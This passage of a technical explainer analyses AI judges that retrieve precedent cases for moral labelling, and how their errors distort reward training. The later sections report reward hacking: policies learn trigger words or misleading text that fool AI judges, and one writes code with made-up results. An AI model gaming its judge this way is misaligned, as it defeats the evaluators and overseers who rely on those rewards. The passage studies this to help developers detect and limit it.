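The developer should report agreement with people separately for common and rare requests, since an average could hide the cases where retrieval matters most. The developer should also reword each request and count how often the label changes, to measure how consistent each method is. A reliable answer requires many more than 50 cases. Suppose that on 10% of cases one judge is right and the other is wrong, and that one judge is 3 percentage points more accurate overall. Detecting this difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance threshold, would require about 870 cases. Rare requests would need their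 own sample of similar size.

### Combining fixed and retrieved examples

A developer can use both methods. Five fixed examples could give the judge the same standard for every response, and a search could add two cases when the request is unusual. For example, it could add them only if the nearest case in the bank is clearly closer to the request than any fixed example is. The judge would then see two adoption cases for the couple hiding an adoption, and no extra cases for someone planning a surprise party.

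The fixed examples should come before the retrieved ones so that the provider can still cache them. With the earlier token counts and prices, a prompt with five fixed and two retrieved examples costs $73.50 per 100,000 labels. If one request in five needs the retrieved examples, the average cost is 0.8 × 45.50 + 0.2 × 73.50, or about $51, which is 12% more than using fixed examples alone. The system would still have to search every time to find out whether a close case existed.

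*Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System* (2025) describes a system that first looks for graded answers to the same exam question, and searches the whole collection only if there are none. An AI judge labelling moral questions could likewise look first for cases about the same dilemma. If it found none, a fixed set of worked examples might be safer than the nearest unrelated cases.

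The fixed part can also be written criteria rather than cases, as in Databricks' MemAlign. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, one model condenses people's judgments on a topic into a short account of what counts as relevant, and a second model applies that account to new documents. In Ke and colleagues' system, removing the decision rules lowered average accuracy from 71.8% to 68.1%, while removing the retrieved examples lowered it only to 69.5%. When sorting billing questions, the system was slightly more accurate without the examples (93.5%) than with them (92.6%).

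When a prompt contains both fixed and retrieved examples, they may conflict. Suppose a fixed example condemns relatives for lying to a frail patient who had asked about their condition, and the search returns a case in which carers approved of such a lie. The judge might follow whichever case looks more like the daughter's request, or whichever comes last, since *Case as Judge* notes that the position of information in a prompt can affect a model's judgment. The developer could instruct the judge to follow the fixed example unless the retrieved case contains a relevant fact that the fixed one lacks. For example, if the mother had earlier refused to hear her results, a retrieved case about such a refusal could change the label. If the retrieved case adds no relevant fact, the judge would keep the fixed example's label, and the developer could send the conflict to people to resolve.

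## How does a retrieval error become a wrong label?

Suppose most people would condemn the message that hides the mother's diagnosis, but the judge labels it acceptable after looking up precedents. The error could come from the case bank, the search, or how the judge used the cases it found, and each needs a different fix.

### Five failures

The bank may contain no suitable case. If people have never judged a concealed diagnosis, the search will still return a case, such as the surprise party, because it always fetches the k nearest cases, however distant they are.

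A suitable case can also be in the collection but never reach the judge. The case of the doctor who lied to a patient might rank sixteenth when the judge reads only fifteen. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) calls this missed retrieval. The label may be the same as if nobody had judged the doctor, but the developer needs to improve the search rather than collect more verdicts.

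The search may also return a lookalike, a case that matches the request in wording but differs in the decisive fact. Suppose people approved of a son who hid a terminal diagnosis from his frail mother after she had asked not to be told. His case resembles the daughter's request except in what the mother wanted, so a judge has less reason to doubt it than the surprise party case. *Z-ICL* (2022) describes a "copying effect", in which a language model tends to repeat the label of an example that closely resembles the new input, whether or not that label is right.

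Sometimes the search finds the right case but the stored verdict is wrong or outdated. The bank might record the doctor's lie as acceptable because someone entered the votes incorrectly, or because people voted before attitudes to telling patients the truth changed. Chen and colleagues at Meta show a prompt about a "weathered graybeard" who tells stories of his youth, taken from their content filter's library. The library marks it as unsafe, and the stored explanation, "fail to query metagen", looks like an error message.

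Finally, the judge may misapply a good precedent. It could dismiss the doctor's case because the daughter isn't a doctor, or let the surprise party case outweigh it, as in the earlier raw vote of 0.66. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) reports a similar problem in its tests of systems that answer factual questions from retrieved documents. In a pilot run, the retrieved text contained the right answer in a third of the cases where one commercial system answered wrongly or declined to answer.

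### Finding the cause of a wrong label

*RAGExplorer* (2026) describes a program that assigns each wrong answer from a question-answering system one main cause. It first checks whether the system answered a question that its documents could not settle, then whether the search found enough of the evidence, and attributes whatever remains to the model that wrote the answer. A developer could examine wrong moral labels in a similar order:

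1. Search the whole bank by hand for a case that ought to govern the request.
2. If there is one, check whether the judge received it.
3. If the judge did, ask people whether they still agree with the stored verdict.
4. If they do, examine how the judge used the case.

A lookalike complicates this because it often replaces the case that the search missed. The developer can add the doctor's case to the prompt without removing the son's case. If the label becomes correct, a better search might have been enough. If it stays wrong, the judge can't distinguish the two cases.

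The most common failure depends on the system. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) attributes 47%, 20% and 34% of the errors made by three AI legal research tools to poor retrieval, and 28%, 61% and 49% to faulty reasoning. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) reports that with its best embedding model, retrieval errors fell sharply and a larger share of the remaining errors came from the language model. A developer who improves the search should therefore expect misapplied precedents to make up more of the errors that remain.

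### How much bad retrieval can a judge tolerate?

Let b be the share of judgments with bad retrieval, meaning that the judge receives no case that ought to govern the request. The chance of a wrong label is then

P(wrong) = b · e_bad + (1 − b) · e_good

where e_bad is the error rate after bad retrieval and e_good is the error rate after good retrieval. Missing cases, missed cases, and lookalikes that replace the right case all add to b. Wrong stored verdicts and misapplied precedents add to e_good.

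As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that 15% of retrievals are bad, and that the judge errs 70% of the time after a bad one and 8% after a good one. Then

P(wrong) = 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.08 = 0.105 + 0.068 = 17.3%

Bad retrievals are only 15% of the total but cause 61% of the wrong labels. If a judge without retrieval errs 20% of the time, the judge with retrieval is slightly better, at about 17%. Its error rate is 0.08 + 0.62b, where b is the share of retrievals that are bad, so it reaches 20% when b ≈ 0.19. Above that share, the developer would do better without precedents.

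The developer could try to improve any of the three numbers:

| Change | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| None | 17.3% |
| Halve bad retrievals, to 7.5% | 12.7% |
| Halve errors after bad retrieval, to 35% | 12.1% |
| Halve errors after good retrieval, to 4% | 13.9% |

A judge that chose between two verdicts at random after a bad retrieval would be wrong half the time. An error rate of 70% therefore means that the precedents are misleading the judge or that these requests are unusually hard. If the judge could recognise bad precedents and do as well as it would without them, bad retrieval would only waste time and money.

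Results on factual questions give some idea of how often a model recovers from poor retrieval. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the retrieved text did not contain enough information. Some of those answers came from the model's own knowledge, and others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. A moral judge will also make lucky guesses, so a correct label doesn't prove that the search worked.

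### Reversing every stored label

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested what their content filter, Class-RAG, would do if every stored label were wrong. They swapped the "safe" and "unsafe" labels throughout its library and removed the explanations. With the original library, the filter had made three mistakes on the 17,260 test prompts.

| Correct label | Prompts | Changed to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
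| Safe | 8,184 | 8,142 (99.49%) |
| Unsafe | 9,076 | 1,115 (12.29%) |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3, the model they fine-tuned to make the filter. It had already been trained to avoid harmful responses, and they think it had memorised what unsafe content looks like. A "safe" label on a violent example contradicts that training, so the label had little effect on the filter. The model had no equally strong association between harmless prompts and the "safe" label.

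The filter's training may have contributed. In one training example, the two nearest unsafe prompts and the two nearest safe ones all describe a surgeon at work in very similar words. A model trained on such examples may learn that harmless-sounding text can be unsafe.

The test doesn't prove that the filter followed the reversed labels when it changed its verdicts on safe prompts. It called 93% of all prompts unsafe, which could also happen if it defaulted to "unsafe" whenever the examples looked odd. A run with correct labels and no explanations would help separate these possibilities, but the researchers don't report one.

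Models not trained to use retrieved examples seem harder to mislead. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that models could keep up to 95% of the benefit of worked examples without seeing which label belonged to which input. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), eight correctly labelled examples raised the average accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 69.5% to 79.3%. Reversed labels lowered its accuracy but never made it adopt the reversed meanings. Class-RAG's model is the same size, but its developers trained it to use retrieved examples and gave it the nearest ones rather than a random sample. Either difference could explain why it was much easier to mislead on safe prompts.

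A moral judge with similar safety training might accept a mistaken "unacceptable" label on the surprise party more readily than a mistaken "acceptable" label on a violent threat. Relying on the same protection in the doctor's case would be risky, since safety training may barely cover hiding a diagnosis. Models can also follow lenient precedents, as Yao and colleagues' refund experiment showed.

A single accuracy figure can hide a bias toward one answer. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested the model Ministral-8B on yes-or-no questions about US housing law. It almost always chose "Yes", so it was right on 100% of the questions where the answer was yes and 0.3% of those where it was no, with an overall accuracy of 54.2%. For moral labels, the developer should report separately how often the judge approves of conduct that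 people condemn and how often it condemns conduct that they accept.

### Unsuitable cases compared with none

Cases with correct verdicts can also make a judge worse if they are barely relevant to what it is judging. Chen and colleagues tested their filter on two outside datasets, once with no examples and once with four from the filter's original library, which they had built from different data. The scores below use the same measure as the filter's earlier results, averaged over clean and altered prompts.

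| What the model saw | I2P++ | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.303 | 0.932 |
| Four examples from the original library | 0.235 | 0.914 |

The two conditions appear to match, with the same test prompts, alterations and measure, and the paper mentions no retraining between them. The unsuitable examples lowered the score in all 18 comparisons, which cover every version of both datasets. If anything, the test favours the unsuitable examples, because the filter was trained on prompts with four examples and the other condition had none.

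Training with examples still seems to have improved the filter, even when it later had none. The developers also trained a separate Llama model that never used examples, and it scored only 0.141 and 0.803. The lesson for a moral judge is to leave the precedents out when the bank has nothing suitable, provided the developer can tell when that is.

### Distance cut-offs

A cut-off discards every case below a minimum similarity, so the search can return nothing. This addresses the first failure, a bank without a suitable case. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, one system declined to answer 289 times, not counting questions that tested deliberate gaps in its documents. In 258 of those refusals (89%), its search had returned no sources. But most of the wrong answers came with sources attached, so checking for an empty search can't catch them.

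A similarity cut-off doesn't help with a lookalike, which is by definition very similar to the request. The cut-off can also remove the right case. In the earlier search, the surprise party had a similarity of 0.84 and the doctor's case 0.80. A cut-off of 0.82 would leave only the party, and the vote for hiding the diagnosis would rise from 0.66 to 1.

### Abstention

Abstaining can prevent a wrong label whatever caused it, but the judge first has to detect a problem, and retrieved text may make that less likely. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Many of the extra answers were correct, but the models also gave wrong answers when the retrieved text was insufficient.

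To detect such cases, the researchers used a second model to classify whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question. The most accurate one they tried, Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples without being given the correct answers. To decide when the answering model should abstain, they combined its confidence with the output of FLAMe, a model that was cheaper to run and matched the human labels on 88%. Among the questions still answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. They did not make the model abstain every time the text was insufficient, because models answered many of those questions correctly.

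A developer could similarly ask a second model whether the precedents settle the daughter's request. The surprise party case alone would not settle it. The son's case might seem to settle it if the second model also overlooks what his mother wanted.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets limits on a judge's uncertainty by testing it on cases with known answers. The judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. It first relies on its own knowledge, searches the web if it is too uncertain, and abstains if it is still too uncertain after searching. The paper chooses the limits so that, with 95% confidence, the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives stays below a target. The formal proof covers limits fixed in advance, but the paper searches through many possible limits, so it also reports a stricter version that corrects for this.

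Such a guarantee needs a fair amount of human data. If a judge gives m verdicts in the test and none is wrong, the upper bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/m). For a bound of 5% or less, the developer needs at least 59 verdicts if all are correct, and more if any are wrong.

Average error stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. But the judges gave few verdicts when the target was strict. On one set of difficult questions, the judge Qwen3-14B gave a verdict 86% of the time when the target error rate was 20%, but only 2% of the time when it was 5%. Retrieval also made the judges more uncertain in 14% to 29% of cases.

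These limits depend on the test cases resembling the ones the judge will see later. A policy's responses change during training, so a developer would have to repeat the test. The judge can also meet an overall target while being confidently wrong about a small group of requests, such as those with lookalikes.

Developers can also train a model to prefer abstaining when evidence is insufficient. Franzone and colleagues took legal questions and removed the passage that answered each one, along with all others on the same topic. For these questions, they counted admitting that the evidence was insufficient as better than attempting an answer. Across these questions and others where the evidence was available, Ministral-8B preferred the better response 59.3% of the time before training and 84.9% after it. Guessing would give 50%. Language models, not lawyers, labelled the responses. A developer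 could test a moral judge in a similar way, by removing the doctor's case and all its variants from the bank and checking whether the judge abstains on the daughter's request.

### Fetching cases from both verdicts

Requiring the search to return the nearest cases from each verdict can help with both missed cases and lookalikes. Dozens of approved concealments can no longer displace the doctor's case from the results. When the judge sees both cases, it may also identify the difference between the doctor's patient and the son's mother.

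*Contrast Matters* (2026) gives some indirect support. It reports that models trained with only similar examples in their prompts copied labels blindly more often than models trained with a mix of more and less similar examples. Examples with contrasting verdicts may not have the same effect.

Class-RAG shows the limit of this remedy. It always fetched two safe and two unsafe examples, but the unsuitable library still lowered its scores. If the bank contains no condemned case about illness or families, the nearest condemned case might be a financial fraud, which would not help the judge assess the daughter's case.

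### Local majority votes

When a bank contains several near-copies of a case, a developer can use the majority verdict to correct mistaken ones. *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (Spaeh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a system that suggests questions a database assistant can answer. The assistant's records of which questions it could answer contain mistakes, so the system groups very similar examples and keeps one from each group, with the label that most of the group shares. The researchers tested the whole system and did not measure the vote's effect separately.

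If three versions of the doctor's case each have an independent 10% chance of carrying a wrong verdict, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Taking the majority helps much less if the errors share a cause. For example, if people voted on all three versions before attitudes changed, all three verdicts are outdated.

The method can also erase a correct exception. The word-counting embedding from earlier gave a similarity of 0.97 between a request in which the mother had asked and one in which she hadn't. A system that treated them as near-copies would give both the label of the more common version. The developer should therefore group cases only if they also match on recorded facts, such as whether the patient asked.

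### Asking the judge to distinguish

The judge needs to be able to reject precedents that only look similar to the case. The risk is that it will also reject good precedents, for example because the daughter has no professional duty.

The illustrative figures show how these effects balance. Suppose the judge recognises 60% of bad retrievals and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. Whenever it rejects the precedents, it decides without them and errs 20% of the time. Its error rate after bad retrieval falls to 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.20, or 40%, while its error rate after good retrieval rises to 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 9.2%. Overall,

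P(wrong) = 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.092 ≈ 13.8%

compared with 17.3% before. On these assumptions, distinguishing would reduce errors until the judge wrongly rejected about 44% of good precedents. The margin would be smaller if bad retrievals were rarer or if the judge did worse on its own.

The developer has to measure both rejection rates with tests. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) adds one update to a safety scenario so that a different answer should become best. Two people checked 88 of its 351 items to see whether the update was plausible and whether it changed the best answer. For a moral judge, the developer could pair the daughter's request with the case of the son whose mother had asked not to be told, and count how often the judge rejects the precedent. The developer could also use pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, like those suggested earlier for testing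 a retriever, to measure how often the judge rejects a precedent it should have followed.

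## What do wrong labels do to the reward a model is trained on?

In the previous section's invented example, the judge gets 17.3% of its labels wrong. Errors scattered at random mostly slow training down, but a cluster of errors around one misleading precedent can teach the policy the wrong behaviour on every request that retrieves that precedent.

### Errors scattered at random

Suppose 80% of people prefer Response B, in which the assistant offers to help the daughter tell her mother the diagnosis. Imagine that each label starts as one randomly chosen person's preference, and that the judge then reverses it with probability e. If a share q of people prefer B, the share of labels that favour B is

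q′ = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(q − ½)

Random errors at rate e multiply the margin between the two responses by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.173, this factor is 0.654, and a true preference of 0.80 appears in the labels as about 0.70.

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these labels gives B an advantage of 0.83 over A, instead of ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. B still gets the higher reward, as it would at any error rate below 50%. The advantage shrinks most in the clearest cases. If 99% of people prefer B, its advantage should be 4.60 but comes out as 1.52. The difference in reward between a serious deception and a debatable one is therefore smaller than it should be.

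The developer needs about 2.3 times as many labels (1/0.654²) to detect the same preference with the same confidence. More labels make the direction of the preference more certain, but they don't restore the lost margin.

The same factor appears when a policy trains directly on verdicts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The policy writes several responses to each request, the judge marks each as good or bad, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. The strength of the signal is proportional to

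J = 1 − FP − FN

where FP is the share of bad responses that the judge accepts and FN is the share of good ones that it rejects. If both equal e, then J = 1 − 2e. In this model, the policy improves when J is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. Rad and colleagues confirmed the pattern by adding artificial errors while training a small model to write Python programs.

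They conclude that errors change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up, and estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Their equations suggest that errors slow learning by more than this late in training. With a perfect judge, the share of bad responses eventually becomes inversely proportional to the square of training time. If the judge rejects any good responses, the share is inversely proportional only to training time itself. Making bad responses a hundred times rarer at that stage means multiplying training time by ten with a perfect judge, and by a hundred with a judge that rejects some good responses.

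Random errors can also do lasting damage. In their survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that collapsed when experimenters reversed the rewards on 30% of maths questions. J was 0.4, so the errors should only have slowed the model's learning.

### Errors that gather around one precedent

In the 17.3% example, errors are concentrated in the requests with bad retrieval. The judge mislabels 70% of those requests, which make up 15% of the total, and 8% of the rest. We should expect this pattern from a search, because a misleading precedent retrieved for one request, such as the surprise party for the daughter's, will also be retrieved for similar requests.

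The factor 1 − 2e is now 0.84 on most requests and −0.4 on the misled ones. A negative factor means the labels favour the wrong response.

How much this changes the policy also depends on the penalty that developers usually apply for moving away from its starting behaviour. For the policy that best balances reward against this penalty, the odds of writing B rather than A are the starting odds multiplied by exp((r_B − r_A)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The table assumes even starting odds and β = 0.2.

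| Labels | Error rate | Share favouring B | Reward advantage of B | How often the policy writes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0% | 0.80 | 1.39 | 99.9% |
| Random errors | 17.3% | 0.70 | 0.83 | 98.4% |
| Clustered errors, 85% of requests | 8% | 0.75 | 1.11 | 99.6% |
| Clustered errors, 15% of requests | 70% | 0.38 | −0.49 | 8% |

Random errors hardly change what the policy does. When the errors are clustered, the policy writes the deceptive message 92% of the time on the misled requests. It still writes B 86% of the time across all requests, so an overall score would hide most of the problem.

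Collecting more labels of the same kind helps when errors are random, but on the misled requests it makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With random errors, the majority favours B 92% of the time with 11 labels and almost always with 101. On the misled requests, the majority favours B 20% of the time with 11 labels and less than 1% of the time with 101.

These figures assume that the reward model can distinguish the misled requests from the others. If it couldn't, it would learn the average preference of 0.70 everywhere, and the correct labels would outweigh the wrong ones. Something like this seems to have happened in another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe. Researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, so the policy was rewarded only for wrong answers to them. Its score on a standard test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for a policy trained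 without errors.

The reversals in that experiment were random, so the affected questions shared no pattern for the policy to learn. Retrieval picks cases by content, so its errors fall on similar requests. The requests that bring back the surprise party will tend to mention families, secrets and sparing someone's feelings, and a reward model can learn that pattern. The real effect of a bad precedent probably lies between the table's 8% and the near-recovery in the maths experiment, depending on how distinctive the affected requests are.

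### Why one correction does not fit every request

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can undo random errors with arithmetic. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces each observed reward R with

(R − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

If the judge has a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, the corrected reward is 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, for a response it accepts and −0.1/0.7, or −0.14, for one it rejects. Good responses then average 1 and bad ones 0, as they would with a perfect judge. When the researchers injected errors at these rates into training on maths problems, policies trained on the corrected rewards performed almost as well as those trained on clean rewards.

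*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses a similar correction. It estimates one pair of error rates for all the training data from a small set of checked examples and leaves rates that differ between requests to future work, which is a serious gap when errors are clustered. Dividing every margin by the overall factor of 0.654 turns 0.84 into 1.28, but it also turns −0.4 into −0.61, which strengthens the wrong signal. The developer would need a separate error rate for each cluster of requests, and a developer who can find the clusters would do better to fix the precedents.

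### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A policy controls its responses but not the requests it receives. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors that depend on the response. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can compute the right answer, and introduced different errors into the program that gave the rewards.

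Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Rejecting correct answers written in a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the program accepted answers that were only close to correct, nearly every wrong answer earned a reward by about step 50, and progress stopped.

In two other runs, the program accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly sound arithmetic and levelled off at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the word was "python", the model started writing code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, since training could collapse even when the program had accepted very few wrong answers at first.

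For a judge that looks up precedents, wrongly approving a response is therefore more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, provided the policy can learn what earns the approval. Including the response in the search query makes this easier, since the policy could learn to imitate approved cases. A trigger also has to work reliably for the policy to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi note that the arithmetic models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

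### Two responses judged against different precedents

Training depends on comparisons between responses, and these can be wrong even when each label is reasonable given its own precedents. Suppose the judge searches separately for precedents for each response to the daughter. Response A is gently worded, so the search retrieves cases that people judged leniently. Response B mentions telling the mother her diagnosis, so the search retrieves cases about tactless doctors, which people judged strictly.

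We can treat each score as the response's real quality, v, plus a shift, c, that depends on how strict the retrieved cases are:

score_B − score_A = (v_B − v_A) + (c_B − c_A)

If the judge uses the same cases to score responses A and B, and the cases shift both scores equally, the shifts cancel. If it uses different cases, the shifts can outweigh the difference in quality. For example, if B is better by 0.2, and the shifts are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the judge will rank A above B 24% of the time.

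GRPO can magnify small shifts, because it usually measures each response against its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose the policy writes four equally good responses. Three score 0.60, and the fourth scores 0.59 because its search returned one stricter case. The advantages are 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. They would be the same if the fourth had scored 0.20, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The policy learns to avoid the fourth response, although it was as good as the others. Some versions of GRPO leave out this division, which limits the effect.

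Experiments on writing code suggest that errors within a group do more harm than errors that the whole group shares. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups kept a policy's best score within 2 points of the score from training without errors. Reversing only 10% of individual rewards lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

### Small changes in wording

A similar problem arises when two people word the same request differently. Suppose one daughter asks for help "hiding the diagnosis" and another asks for help "sparing her the news", and the judge sees the three most similar cases for each. The doctor's case ranks third for the first daughter, with a similarity of 0.80. The second daughter's wording lowers its similarity to 0.78, so a case about a postponed announcement, at 0.79, takes third place. The judge then sees the doctor's case only for the first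 daughter.

Such changes act like random errors if they are haphazard, but if a phrase reliably causes certain cases to be retrieved, the reward model can learn to score by the phrase. Suppose 90% of labels favour B when the request contains "hiding" and 30% do when it contains "sparing", with equal numbers of each. A reward model that did not use the wording would give B an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. One that uses the wording would learn an advantage of 2.20 for "hiding" and −0.85 for "sparing". The policy would then help with the deception when a user described it as "sparing" someone.

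### Fetching cases once for each request

The simplest remedy for mismatched responses is to search once, using only the request, and judge every response against the same cases. This also takes less compute. If the policy writes eight responses to a request, the system needs one search instead of eight.

The judge still has to decide how each case applies to each response. The doctor's case counts against Response A, which hides the diagnosis, but gives no reason to condemn B. If the judge instead let a vote among the cases decide the label, both responses would get the same label and the policy would learn nothing from comparing them.

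The earlier remedy, searching with several versions of a question, would also make the two daughters much more likely to get the same cases.

Searching on the request alone can miss cases that are relevant only to a particular response. If the policy writes a message that is true but evasive, the most useful precedent may be about evasion, which the daughter never mentioned.

*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this trade-off. A process reward model rates each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The paper's model first retrieves similar questions, along with solutions whose steps people or programs have marked as correct or incorrect. It then searches those solutions for steps like the one it is rating. The search is limited to those solutions because the letter p,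 for example, might stand for a prime number in one problem and a probability in another.

The researchers measured how well the model found the first wrong step in a solution. The scores combine its accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. The second column shows the scores on the hardest of the four datasets.

| What the model retrieved | Average score | Hardest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.9 | 50.9 |
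| Similar steps only | 63.0 | 56.3 |
| Similar questions only | 65.0 | 54.4 |
| Both | 65.8 | 57.3 |

Every solution to a question gets the same similar questions as references, and these shared references alone produced 5.1 of the 5.9 points gained on average. On the hardest problems, references chosen for the particular step helped more. Zhu and colleagues did not use their model to train a policy, and they warn that two questions can be similar in meaning without requiring similar knowledge.

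Pooling could give a moral judge some of both benefits. The system would search with the request and with each response, then show the judge the combined results for every response. If only one response retrieved a case about evasion, the judge would still see that case when judging the others. But pooling lets the policy influence the search again, so the developer would have to watch for responses that retrieve lenient cases.

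Sharing cases doesn't make a misleading precedent less misleading. If the judge sees only the surprise party case, it will compare every response to the daughter's request with that case and may consistently prefer the wrong response.

### What happened when researchers trained policies on AI judges

None of the studies discussed here trained a policy on moral labels from a judge that looks up precedents. The closest evidence comes from policies trained on other kinds of AI judges.

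*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether a judge's agreement with a trusted standard predicts how well a policy trained with that judge performs. The researchers used the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce them. They then used these judges to train three policies on ordinary requests, such as writing an essay, and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' responses.

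Most policies trained with judges that scored without reasoning first eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a while and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without getting better at the task. Larger judges delayed it but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not prevent it either. Judges that reasoned before scoring gave mixed results.

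| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (100 is perfect) | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion parameters, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

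The judge with rubrics agreed with the standard slightly more often than the best reasoning judge did, but the policies trained with it still went wrong. Like rubrics, precedents give a judge more guidance for each request, so they too could raise agreement on a fixed test without keeping a policy from going wrong in training.

The last row is less encouraging than it looks. The researchers read 100 responses from a policy trained with a smaller judge of the same kind, with four billion parameters, and found that the policy consistently wrote text that misled the judge instead of answering well. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. When GPT-4.1 judged a public creative writing benchmark, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A developer who trains on precedent-based labels should therefore have people read the policy's responses, because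 the same text may also mislead a second AI judge.

The judge's errors can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once a stronger model was writing them. An error rate measured before training may therefore soon be out of date. A single training run can also mislead. In another study they cite, 5 of 10 runs with the same judge collapsed on a set of maths problems.

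### Giving the cases to the policy instead

The method that Jin and colleagues call case-augmented deliberative alignment puts cases on the other side of the training process. It builds on deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. In the new method, the policy sees a short rule and some illustrative cases, reasons about a harmful request and responds. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the cases:

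| What the policy did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Complied with the harmful request | −1 |
| Refused without giving any reasoning | 0 |
| Refused and gave reasoning | 1 |

After a Llama model with eight billion parameters was trained with rewards on 500 harmful requests, 20.4% of a set of automated attacks succeeded against it, down from 44.4%. Training it to imitate written examples of case-based reasoning, without rewards, only reduced this to 30.5%. The model trained with rewards also answered 89.1% of safe requests, up slightly from 88.0%. A second model improved much less on the same attacks, from 84.0% to 76.2%.

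A misleading case does less harm when the policy reads it than when the judge does. If the case persuades the policy to comply, the reward is −1, and training pushes the policy away from that response. If the case misleads the judge, the reward itself is wrong, and nothing later in training corrects it.

But the reward works only because the researchers knew in advance that the policy should refuse every request in the training set. Nobody knows in advance how the policy should respond to the daughter's request. Even if a developer gave the policy the precedents, people or an AI judge would still have to decide whether its message was acceptable.

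A reward model that doesn't see the cases can supply that decision. *ESCRAG-R1* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one for emotional-support conversations. The policy drafts a reply, uses the draft to look up three examples of good counselling, and writes a final reply, which a separately trained reward model scores. The trained policy averaged 8.63 in the paper's evaluation, while the model it started from averaged 7.97 with the same kind of retrieval. However, GPT-5-chat both selected the preferences that trained the reward model and graded the final replies, so part of the gain may only show that the policy learned to write replies that GPT-5-chat rates highly.
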